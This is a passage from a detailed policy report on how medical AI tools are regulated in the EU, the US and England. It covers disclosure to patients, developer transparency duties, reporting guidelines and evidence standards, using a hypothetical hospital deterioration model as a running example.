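Article 50 of the AI Act does not require developers to make transcription tools announce themselves to patients, because the European Commission lists these tools among the systems that do not interact directly with people. The article also requires developers to put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated text, including summaries but not transcripts. Products on sale before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*.

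The Commission allows an exception for technical documents that stay within an organisation. Developers of note-taking tools will struggle to use it if patients or other hospitals receive the summaries. Still, a mark that only software can read is of little use to a patient who doesn't know to check for it.

England has the clearest rules for this situation. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that doctors can rely on implied rather than explicit consent when they use the tool for a patient's own care. They must still tell the patient at the start of the session, because people cannot be assumed to know about such a new technology. The guidance includes a script in which the doctor explains that the tool will record the conversation, that the doctor will check the notes, and that the tool makes no decisions about care.

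If the patient says no, the doctor cannot use the tool, but may explain that this could mean less time for conversation or less structured notes. NHS England distinguishes this refusal, which rests on the common law duty of confidentiality, from a formal objection under data protection law. An organisation can override a formal objection if it has compelling grounds, but in practice the refusal decides whether the tool is used. NHS England also expects the spoken notice to become unnecessary for patients who already know the technology. This could weaken the safeguard, because people rarely refuse a tool that nobody has mentioned to them.

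| Question | California | Germany | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the patient agree to the recording? | Yes, as must everyone else in the conversation | Yes | Implied consent is enough, but the patient can refuse |
| Must anyone tell the patient about it? | Yes, in order to get consent | Yes, under data protection law and to get consent | Yes, at the start of the session |
| Must the text show that AI helped to write it? | Not if a clinician has reviewed it | Summaries need a machine-readable mark | A visible line is good practice |

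A patient who agrees to be recorded does not thereby agree to every later use of the recording. Van Alstin reports in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio faces a class action for allegedly letting Abridge take recordings off site and use them to improve its products. Ohio generally allows a recording if one participant consents, and that participant could be the doctor, so patients there may have more reason to worry about secondary use than about the recording itself. NHS England tells organisations to make sure suppliers use a patient's data only for that patient's care.

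Patients may also want to hear the recording, for example to show that the note is wrong. In England they can request a copy while the recording exists, and the organisation must then pause its deletion. But it may delete the audio as soon as the doctor approves the summary, so many patients will ask too late. A Washington judge ruled in 2026 that patients had no right to such recordings and likened them to handwritten notes, according to the American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The comparison is not very convincing, because a recording contains the patient's words, not only the doctor's.

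### What patients say they want

Most people say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. For *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2024), Platt, Nong and colleagues surveyed 2,021 US adults. About 63% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them, and fewer than 5% said it was not true at all. However, a survey like this makes notification seem to have no drawbacks, and it does not show how many people would read the notice.

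Patients can become less willing to consent to AI when they learn more about it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (2025), Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues asked 103 patients about AI note-taking. With only basic information, 81.6% were willing to consent. The share fell to 55.3% when they heard details of the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved. The sample is small, but a drop this large suggests that some patients who agree to a quick "do you mind if I use this for my notes?" would refuse if they understood the arrangement.

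Disclosure can also reduce trust in the advice. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people answers to medical questions and varied only the stated author. Participants rated the same advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed it came from AI, even if the label said a doctor had worked with the AI. Hospitals therefore may not be able to reassure patients by mentioning human review.

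The effect seems smaller for ordinary messages. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (2025), Cavalier and colleagues surveyed 1,455 members of a Duke University Health System patient panel. Respondents slightly preferred AI drafts to human ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Telling them that AI had written the message reduced their satisfaction by about 0.1 points, and more than three quarters were satisfied either way. Both experiments used hypothetical situations, so neither shows whether patients who learn that AI was used in their care skip treatment or change doctors. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* asks organisations to watch for patients who hesitate to seek care because of the tools, and this monitoring would provide more useful evidence.

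A small loss of satisfaction is a poor reason not to tell patients that AI is used in their care. If knowing would change a patient's decision, a hospital that hides the AI's use gets consent that the patient might otherwise have withheld.

### Does ordinary consent already cover AI?

Doctors do not ask permission for every instrument they use. A patient who agrees to a blood test does not separately approve the laboratory's software, and hospitals calculated early warning scores by hand for years without asking patients. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen found little support in existing US consent law for a general duty to disclose the use of AI. English law requires doctors to discuss reasonable alternatives and material risks, meaning risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant.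 Using a score that only prompts a nurse to check on a patient may not count as a material risk. Extra consent forms could also distract patients from the risks of the treatment.

One argument for telling patients is that some AI changes the risks of their care, or changes who makes the decisions. If a doctor relies on a model that works poorly for patients of a certain age, those patients face a risk they would not expect from the doctor's own judgement. In 2018, the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A patient screened this way who assumes that a doctor has looked at the scan has misunderstood what they agreed to, and a general consent form does not correct that.

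*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) suggests separating these cases by how likely the tool is to cause physical harm and whether patients could act on the information. Under this approach, hospitals need not tell patients about software that orders supplies. They should tell patients about a note-taking tool, because patients can easily refuse it, and a doctor should ask patients before software replaces a clinician's diagnosis.

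It is harder to decide whether patients should be asked about the ward model or only told. An error could kill someone, but a patient who has just arrived with pneumonia would gain little from discussing alarm thresholds, and refusing the model would usually leave them with fewer checks. Separate consent would therefore add paperwork but do little for patients. A plain notice at admission, naming someone who can answer questions about the score, would take little effort and go further than EU law requires. Group B should still honour a refusal, so its manual checks must be good enough to protect a patient without the model. It also needs those checks for when the software is down.

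## What must developers disclose about how a system was built and how well it works?

Developers disclose different amounts to different people. A regulator may see the whole technical file in confidence. Group B gets instructions for using the ward model, plus anything it negotiated in its contract, and whoever answers patients' questions there can pass on only what the developer has disclosed. Researchers rely mostly on published studies, and the public relies on a short summary, if there is one.

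These documents describe the model in general but don't explain individual outputs, such as why an alarm went off for the patient in bed 12. For that, many developers use Shapley values, which estimate how far each variable moved a patient's score from the average. The method averages the variable's effect over every order in which the variables could be added. Suppose the average risk is 2% and this patient's risk is 14%. The screen might attribute 6 percentage points to breathing rate, 4 to oxygen and 3 to age, and subtract 1 for normal blood pressure. The nurse can then see what raised the score, but has to check the documentation to find out how often such scores are wrong.

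### Files and instructions under the AI Act

The AI Act's documentation duties, like its other high-risk requirements, apply to the ward model from August 2028. Article 11 requires the developer to keep a technical file on the model. The file must cover the model's design and main assumptions, where the training data came from and how staff selected, labelled and cleaned them, the test results with signed and dated reports, and the model's accuracy for particular groups of patients. Because the ward model is also a medical device, one file can serve both the AI Act and medical device law. The developer keeps the file for ten years and shows it to the notified body and the authorities, but not to Group B.

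Group B gets the instructions for use, which Article 13 governs. The instructions must state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and how staff should interpret and oversee the output. The developer has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and describe any features that explain outputs only "where applicable". A developer with poor results for patients over 80 would have a motive to decide that reporting them is not appropriate, though the notified body could disagree.

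Developers have to disclose much less to the public. Those who build the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage software, must upload the instructions for use to a public EU database, but the ward model is not on that list. EU device law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and class III devices. Patients could therefore read one for the ward model if an assessor put it in class III, but probably not if it stayed in class IIb.

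### What device regulators recommend

In June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They define transparency as how clearly the developer communicates appropriate information to the relevant audiences, including the device's intended use, development, performance and, when available, the model's logic. Explainability is narrower because it covers only how well someone can explain that logic in a way a person can understand. A device can therefore be transparent in the regulators' sense without being explainable.

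The principles also cover when and how developers should disclose information. For example, a buyer needs test results before signing, and a nurse needs an on-screen warning when a vital sign is missing. The regulators recommend telling users when a device changes or the developer discovers a new risk. They don't specify which figures developers should publish.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices is more specific. It recommends that the label say the device uses AI and describe its inputs, outputs, degree of automation, development data, test data, performance and known limitations. The label should also include instructions for monitoring performance. An appendix contains a sample model card, a short standard form for these facts, and the agency suggests including one in the public summary too.

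### The 31 source attributes

The most detailed American list of required disclosures comes from a rule on patient record software. ONC certifies this software, and hospitals need certified products to take part in some Medicare programmes. In its proposal to loosen the rules, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office was then called, said that 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021.

A 2024 rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified software to show "source attributes" for its predictive tools by 31 December 2024. The definition of such a tool, quoted in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers technology that learns relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The information had to be in plain language and appear on the screen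 or behind a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association.

The rule's 31 attributes fall into nine groups. The entries below are invented but typical of what a careful developer could write about the ward model.

| Group | Attributes | Entry for the ward model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and output | 4 | A private company financed by investors; the output is a predicted risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours |
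| Purpose | 4 | For adults on general wards; nurses and doctors use it to help decide whom to examine |
| Cautions | 2 | Not for children or maternity wards; unreliable if vital signs are more than eight hours old |
| Training data and inputs | 4 | 240,000 admissions to Group A from 2016 to 2023, excluding stays under four hours; age and sex are inputs, race is not; 6% of patients were over 85 |
| Fairness in development | 2 | The developer compared missed cases by age, sex and race, and retrained the model once to reduce misses in older patients |
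| External validation | 4 | A university team tested it on 60,000 past admissions to two hospitals in another state |
| Performance | 5 | AUROC of 0.86 at Group A and 0.79 elsewhere; alarms catch 40% of cases overall but 31% in patients over 85; no study of the effect on deaths |
| Monitoring | 4 | The developer checks accuracy and fairness every six months; results at Group B are not yet available |
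| Updates | 2 | One new version a year; the developer corrects serious faults within 30 days |

In ten minutes, Group B could learn from this that the model ranks patients less accurately outside the hospitals that supplied its data, and that it misses more than two thirds of the cases among the oldest patients. Nobody knows whether it saves lives. A hospital with many patients in their late eighties might still buy the model, but would be unwise to reduce its nurses' rounds because of it.

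The rule required less than the list suggests. Developers could mark some attributes as unavailable, including external validation, so a card could be complete even if nobody had tested the tool elsewhere. The duty also applied only when a tool came as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. Group B would get the attributes if the record system's developer supplied the ward model, but if Group B bought the model directly from the company that built it, the rule did not oblige that company to provide them. The rule also did not cover models that hospitals had built for themselves.

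### Why ONC removed the requirement

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the source attributes in a draft rule called HTI-5. The final version, which came out on 26 October 2026, left out much of the original plan. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*) but removed 14 (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still removed the source attributes. Developers will also no longer have to manage the risks of their predictive tools or keep the information about them up to date (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

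Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's three main reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The proposal had also cited the White House's deregulatory policy on AI.

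A large majority of those who commented on the model cards opposed removing them. Some argued that the cards' real readers are the staff who buy, govern and check software, rather than clinicians treating patients. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels, which is apt because a label can help someone choose food even if nobody reads it during the meal. ONC's point about bedside use is probably right, but it supports moving the cards to the purchasing file rather than abolishing them.

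The argument from cost is hard to judge. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it does not measure what the model cards cost. In the proposal, ASTP/ONC reported that developers complained about having to support predictive tools that use any item in a national set of standard data, even the type of a patient's phone number. That requirement sounds wasteful, but the agency could have dropped it and kept the description of the training data.

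Leaving safety to the FDA creates a gap, because in January 2026 the FDA decided not to enforce device rules against many risk scores. A developer that wants to stay outside device review, or to benefit from the FDA's new leniency, must still let clinicians check the basis for each recommendation, which usually means disclosing something about the data and the validation. Nonalgorithmic therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that the anti-discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for tools outside device review. That rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find out whether their tools use variables such as race, sex or age, so hospitals will now have to ask the developer.

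Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. This is good advice for Group B if it has a legal department and several developers competing for its business. A small rural hospital with one record system and no realistic alternative has little power to insist.

### Reporting guidelines for researchers

Researchers who publish a study of the ward model have a different checklist to follow for each kind of study. A study can satisfy every item on its checklist even if the model is poor.

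| Guideline | Kind of study | Length | When the ward model's team would use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, 2024 | Developing or testing a prediction model | 27 items | To report training and tests at other hospitals |
| TRIPOD-LLM, 2025 | Studies of large language models in health care | 19 main items | If it added a language model to summarise nurses' notes |
| STARD-AI, 2025 | Accuracy of a diagnostic test | 40 items | Not for this model, but for software that finds pneumonia on an X-ray |
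| DECIDE-AI, 2022 | Early, small-scale use with real patients | 17 AI-specific and 10 general items | To report the first months on two wards |
| SPIRIT-AI, 2020 | Protocol for a clinical trial | 15 items added to SPIRIT | To publish the plan for a randomised trial |
| CONSORT-AI, 2020 | Results of a randomised trial | 14 items added to CONSORT | To report whether the alarms changed outcomes |

The AI-specific items cover details that older checklists for drug trials did not need. CONSORT-AI requires authors to state which version of the software they tested, what happened when input data were missing or poor, and how the software's errors arose. DECIDE-AI adds items about the system's users, such as how much training they had and whether they followed its advice.

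Kolbinger, Veldhuizen and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, found 26 guidelines published between 2009 and 2023, 21 of them since 2020. Together they contain 37 distinct items. Only nine of the guidelines came from a documented consensus process with the relevant groups, such as several rounds of questionnaires among experts. Eleven had no formal consensus process or did not describe one clearly. Twenty covered work before clinical trials, and 12 of those applied to a single field, such as dentistry or skin cancer. The six for clinical research were all general, and four of them had a documented consensus process.

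A researcher may therefore find several checklists for building a skin cancer model but few for testing one on patients, partly because researchers build far more models than they test that way. Kolbinger and colleagues sorted the guidelines by hand, and two reviewers initially disagreed on 15 of the 52 full texts they considered for inclusion, so another team might have produced a somewhat different list. TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI appeared too late for the review.

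A well-drafted reporting guideline can still be hard to use. Four assessors scored nine of them with AGREE II, the appraisal tool that Wang and colleagues also used. DECIDE-AI scored highest for rigour at 79%, followed by SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI at about 76% each. Scores were weakest for applicability, with one as low as 26%. Applicability covers whether a guideline describes what helps or hinders its use, supplies tools, considers the cost and sets criteria for auditing compliance. Expecting a cost estimate from a checklist for authors seems harsh, but audit criteria are a fairer demand, because without them a journal editor can't easily tell whether an author who ticks "training data described" has described the data adequately.

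In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI reporting guidelines* (2024), Martindale and colleagues checked 65 trials. The median trial reported 90% of the items that CONSORT-AI requires, although only ten trials mentioned using the checklist. Trial reports often left out the version of the algorithm and whether anyone else could access it. A hospital needs both facts to know whether the product on sale is the one tested in the trial. Only three of the 52 journals that published the trials explicitly endorsed or required CONSORT-AI.

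### What developers publish about authorised devices

When the FDA clears a device, it usually posts a summary that the developer has written. Several teams have checked what these summaries contain.

*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (Mehta et al., 2025) scored summaries for 1,012 AI devices in 17 categories, including data sources, data set size, demographics and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts issued their machine learning principles in 2021, and a before-and-after comparison cannot establish that the principles caused the increase.

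In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by mid-2023:

| Information | Share of summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Study design | 46.7% |
| Size of the training sample | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases detected) | 76.0% |
| Specificity (share of healthy patients correctly cleared) | 78.0% |
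| Demographics | 95.5% |

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered almost the same set of summaries and found that 3.6% reported patients' race or ethnicity and about 18% reported their age. The age figure is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' 4.5% for demographics in general, so the two teams probably required different amounts of detail before counting an item as reported. By either standard, a hospital usually could not tell from the summary whether the device had been tested on patients like its own.

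These audits measure what the public can read. The FDA may have received much more in the confidential part of the application, so a missing figure doesn't prove that the developer never measured it, but Group B can't see that part either. Some measures also don't suit every product. For example, sensitivity means little for software that sharpens an image.

European products are documented no better. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024), Fehr, Citro and colleagues scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products with a CE mark. The median score was 29% of the maximum, and the highest was 61%. The biggest gaps were in information about training data, ethical considerations and limits on use. The sample is small and covers only one specialty, but radiology has more AI products than any other field and its buyers are among the most experienced.

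### The trade secret objection

Developers object that detailed disclosure helps competitors. A rival that knew how the ward model's team had cleaned its data, chosen its variables and defined deterioration could save years of work. Smaller companies may have few assets besides this knowledge, and if copying is easy, investors will have less reason to fund careful development.

This is a reasonable argument for keeping code, model weights and the details of data preparation confidential, but a poor one for withholding test results. None of the 31 source attributes requires a developer to hand over code or patients' records. The eCARTv5 team published its data sources, method, most important variables and results at other hospitals, and AgileMD still sells the product. A competitor would learn from the ward model's card that the model misses many patients over 85, but Group B needs to know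 this, and hiding it protects the developer's sales more than its invention.

The law can limit who sees information that really is sensitive. Under the AI Act, authorities may inspect training data and, as a last resort, source code, but they must keep trade secrets confidential. The EU's Court of Justice held in the February 2025 case on automated decisions that a company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. The company must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Confidential inspection works well for checking a developer's honesty, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two products, so buyers still need to see the performance figures.

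### Does a system that works need to be explainable?

Some researchers think that regulators and ethicists ask for the wrong kind of transparency. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because they had evidence that it worked, even though they didn't know how. London argues that theories about how treatments work are often wrong, so demanding an explanation can favour a worse tool with a plausible explanation over one that has proved accurate.

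In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) also object on technical grounds that explanations of single outputs are approximations and can be misleading. A heat map may show that one part of a lung influenced a model's output, but not whether the influence came from the shape of the heart or from a shadow. Clinicians tend to assume the reason they find most sensible. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing to explanations at the bedside.

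In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or by 9.1 points when it came with heat maps explaining its output. The difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Some heat maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, which should have exposed the fault but mostly did not. The clinicians saw only a few cases online, so people who work with a system every day might learn to read its heat maps better.

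The best reply to London concerns errors that ordinary testing can't detect. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real because hospitals treated these patients as emergencies and often sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model's score to decide who could go home might have discharged patients who needed that care. The rule would have looked accurate in tests on more records from the same hospitals, and the team found it because they could read the model.

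Aspirin also differs from such a model because randomised trials measured what happened to patients who took it, whereas most evaluations of medical AI measure only whether it predicts past records correctly. London's argument works for a system with good trials behind it, but somebody should examine how a system works internally if its only evidence is an AUROC.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019) that developers should build models people can read, which she says are often just as accurate as black boxes on structured data. For ward patients, readable models may be somewhat less accurate. The National Early Warning Score, which a nurse can add up by hand, ranked patients less accurately than eCARTv5 did. But a better readable model could be built, so this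 comparison probably exaggerates the loss of accuracy.

For Group B, performance figures should come first, because a nurse can't judge from a list of contributing variables whether the ward model is generally reliable. The list can still help the nurse check individual alarms. If an alarm is due mainly to breathing rate, the nurse can recount the patient's breaths and find out in a minute whether someone typed 42 instead of 24.

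## What evidence must a system have before it is used?

A performance figure is only as good as the test behind it. The ward model can go through five steps of testing, which generally become harder and more expensive:

1. Accuracy on held-out data: the developer sets aside some of Group A's admissions before training, then checks how well the model predicts what happened to those patients.
2. Accuracy at other sites: someone repeats the check at hospitals that supplied no training data.
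3. Effect on clinicians' decisions: researchers compare what nurses and doctors do with and without the score.
4. Effect on patients: researchers compare deaths or other outcomes with and without the model.
5. Cost: an economist weighs the licence, the installation and the extra nursing time against any benefit.

A model can perform well in its developer's tests but poorly on another site's patients. Epic, a large supplier of patient record software, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis alarm, but researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on their own patients in 2021. The alarm missed 67% of patients with sepsis yet went off for 18% of all inpatients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents the case as a consequence of weak evidence behind FDA clearance.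 But Epic sold the model without clearance, so the case instead supports testing at other sites.

Some of the best evidence on the fourth step for a product like the ward model comes from Kaiser Permanente, a US health system. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) evaluates an alarm that 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals introduced at different times. Nurses watched the alerts remotely and contacted the hospital's rapid response team. Among patients whose score reached the alert threshold, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system than without it. The hospitals did not adopt it in random order, so other improvements may explain part of the difference. The study also tested the alarm and the remote nurses together, so Group B could not expect the same benefit from the software alone.

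### Routes to the US market

The FDA has three main routes to market, and nearly all AI devices take the least demanding one. *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations* (Golshani and Joseph, 2026) counted 1,430 AI device authorisations up to the end of 2025.

| Route | When it applies | What the developer must show | Share of AI authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to it | 96.2% |
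| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, and no similar device exists | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 2.6% |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | The same assurance, usually with clinical trials | 1.2% |

The FDA calls the earlier device the predicate. Two devices are substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and any difference in technology does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The developer must also show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

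Suppose the ward model's developer names eCARTv5 as its predicate. Both products warn staff about deteriorating ward patients. If the developer shows that the ward model is about as accurate on past admissions, the FDA can clear it without any study of whether patients do better. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* points out that equivalence supports only the conclusion that the new device adds no new hazards and works at least as well as the old one. If the old one does not help patients, the new one may not either. Small differences can also accumulate over several clearances until the latest device has little in common with the first, which is called "predicate creep".

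The predicate does not have to contain AI. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, developers of the AI devices cleared in 2024 relied on 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not AI-based. Predicates can also differ from the new device in other ways. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* (Freyer, Buch and colleagues, 2026) examined 36 AI devices for intensive care on sale in the US or the EU. Three of the US devices, including one that checks the position of breathing tubes on chest X-rays, had predicates for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

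A device that claims equivalence may still have to be tested. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines which "special controls" apply. These are extra requirements for a type of device, and they can include clinical testing. eCARTv5 took the 510(k) route, and the FDA based its decision on the tests at 21 hospitals, according to Medical Device Network. But the clearance record on Innolitics' *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite* page lists measures of accuracy, such as AUROC and sensitivity, which are strong evidence for the second step but no evidence for the fourth.

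### The FDA's draft and the guidance it withdrew

The most detailed American advice on testing is in the FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which also contains the sample model card. Finalising it was a second-tier priority for fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive. In October 2026 the agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version will not be binding either.

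On a rough reading of the draft, Group A's records would not be enough to test the ward model, because test data should generally come from sites that played no part in development. Three or more geographically diverse US sites or health systems may be appropriate. The people who build the model should not see the test data, and they should fix the criteria for success in advance. The developer should also record which version it tested, so that nobody can adjust the model after seeing the results.

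The FDA lists several kinds of analysis that software for predicting outcomes may need, including discrimination and calibration. The AUROC measures discrimination. Calibration is whether the predicted risks are right. If the model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk, about 100 of them should deteriorate. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUROC unchanged, but Group B's alarm would go off far too often at any fixed threshold.

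The draft also covers the third step. When software assists a clinician, the agency wants to know how the two perform together. In imaging, this usually means a reader study, in which radiologists interpret scans with and without the software. That design suits the ward model poorly, because nurses respond to signs such as grey skin and shortness of breath, and a written case leaves most of these out. The draft mentions clinical outcome studies as one possible source of evidence but does not generally call for them.

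In January 2026 the FDA withdrew an older guidance document, from 2017, on the clinical evaluation of software. It had adopted a text from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, that divides the evidence into three parts:

- Valid clinical association: is there a real link between the output and the condition? For the ward model, do changes in breathing rate and the other inputs precede deterioration?
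- Analytical validation: does the software process its inputs correctly and reliably?
- Clinical validation: does the output achieve its purpose in the intended patients and setting?

Saudi Arabia's regulator still requires all three parts of this scheme, according to *Regulating AI-Based Medical Devices in Saudi Arabia*, and EU guidance on medical software uses a very similar division. The withdrawal leaves the FDA without final guidance on testing AI devices in general, although it has some for particular types, such as software that marks suspicious areas on scans. Developers can still ask the agency about their plans before they apply. That helps the company that asks, but Group B has no published standard to hold the developer to.

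### What the EU, the IMDRF, WHO and NICE ask for

EU device law requires a clinical evaluation of every device, including software. The developer decides how much clinical evidence the intended purpose requires and justifies that decision. For the ward model, a notified body checks it. A new study on patients is normally compulsory only for implants and class III devices, and some of these are exempt. If the ward model is in class IIb, its developer could rely on past records, published research and data on an equivalent device. However, the test of equivalence is stricter than in the US, and the developer needs sufficient access to the other device's data.

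The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive effect on a person's health, including outcomes related to diagnosis and effects on how patients are managed. A developer can therefore argue that an accurate warning is itself a benefit. From August 2028, the AI Act will add requirements on data quality and accuracy, but it won't require trials either.

The IMDRF published ten principles of good machine learning practice in January 2025, building on the 2021 list from the American, Canadian and British regulators. The principles call for representative data, separate training and test sets, tests under clinically relevant conditions, and assessment of the human and the AI as a team. They do not specify how many sites or patients are enough.

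WHO's *Generating evidence for artificial intelligence-based medical devices* (2021) covers a product's training, validation and use, with cervical cancer screening as its example. It focuses particularly on poorer countries, where hospitals often import software that nobody has tested on similar patients. In its 2023 regulatory considerations, WHO suggested grading the evidence by risk. Randomised trials could suit the highest-risk tools, and others could be tested prospectively in real use with a suitable comparison.

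England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on what is worth paying for. Its evidence standards framework for digital health, which has covered AI since 2022, contains 21 standards and sorts products into three tiers by risk. Companies whose products diagnose, treat or guide clinical decisions should show that the products deliver their claimed benefits in a setting relevant to the UK. They should also estimate the effect on budgets and, where a lot of money is at stake, cost-effectiveness. The framework is voluntary, but NHS buyers can use it to question a product that already has regulatory approval.

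| Framework | Held-out data | Other sites | Clinicians' decisions | Patient outcomes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance, with the 2025 draft | Yes | Recommended | Recommended for many decision aids | Rarely | No |
| EU device law | Yes | Depends on intended purpose | Depends on intended purpose | Depends on the claimed benefit | No |
| IMDRF principles | Yes | Representative data, no set number of sites | Yes | No | No |
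| WHO, 2021 and 2023 | Yes | Yes | As part of tests in real use | Trials for the highest risks | No |
| NICE | Yes | UK-relevant setting | If the company claims a benefit there | If the company claims a benefit there | Yes |

*Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, notes that frameworks agree more on principles than on thresholds of evidence. A universal minimum AUROC would make little sense because 0.80 could be better than current practice on one ward and worse in another specialty. Frameworks could still state which kinds of product need to reach the third or fourth step, but only WHO comes close to doing so.

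### Representative data and results for subgroups

A model's average performance can hide a group of patients for whom it works badly. The FDA draft therefore recommends reporting results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and equipment. Developers should also explain how any foreign patients compare with American ones, and the agency may want a higher proportion of US data for AI than for other devices. The AI Act will require training and test data to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used, taking the geographical setting into account.

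Under the FDA draft, a study need not be large enough to settle how well the model works in a subgroup unless the developer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. Suppose the developer tests the ward model on 10,000 admissions. About 600 of the patients are over 85, 48 of those deteriorate, and the model catches 15 of the 48, or 31%. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%. That range includes the model's overall figure of 40%, so even if the developer reported everything the FDA recommends, Group B could not tell whether the model really works less well for its oldest patients or the low figure was due to chance.

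The fullest advice on data comes from STANDING Together, an international project described in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, and a panel voted on the draft items in four rounds. The project produced 29 recommendations in two parts. One part is for people who compile data sets and covers how to document who is included, who is missing and what limitations the data have. The other is for people who use the data, who should look for groups at risk of harm and test how well the model performs in those groups. The recommendations are voluntary, and the project team does not want developers to treat them as a checklist.

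Alderman and colleagues give examples of two different problems. In the first, a model for detecting acute kidney injury worked less well for women because its training data contained too few of them. More data from women could fix that. In the second, a US program estimated how much care patients needed from how much their care had cost. Less had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. Adding more Black patients to the data would not have helped, because the program was predicting cost instead of need.

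The ward model could also have the second problem. It learns to predict death or transfer to intensive care, but a transfer depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed. If Group A's doctors rarely sent frail patients to intensive care, those who deteriorated but survived on the ward count in the training data as patients who were fine. Testing the model against the same outcome would not reveal the error, at Group A or at any hospital where doctors do the same.

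### How much evidence do products on sale have?

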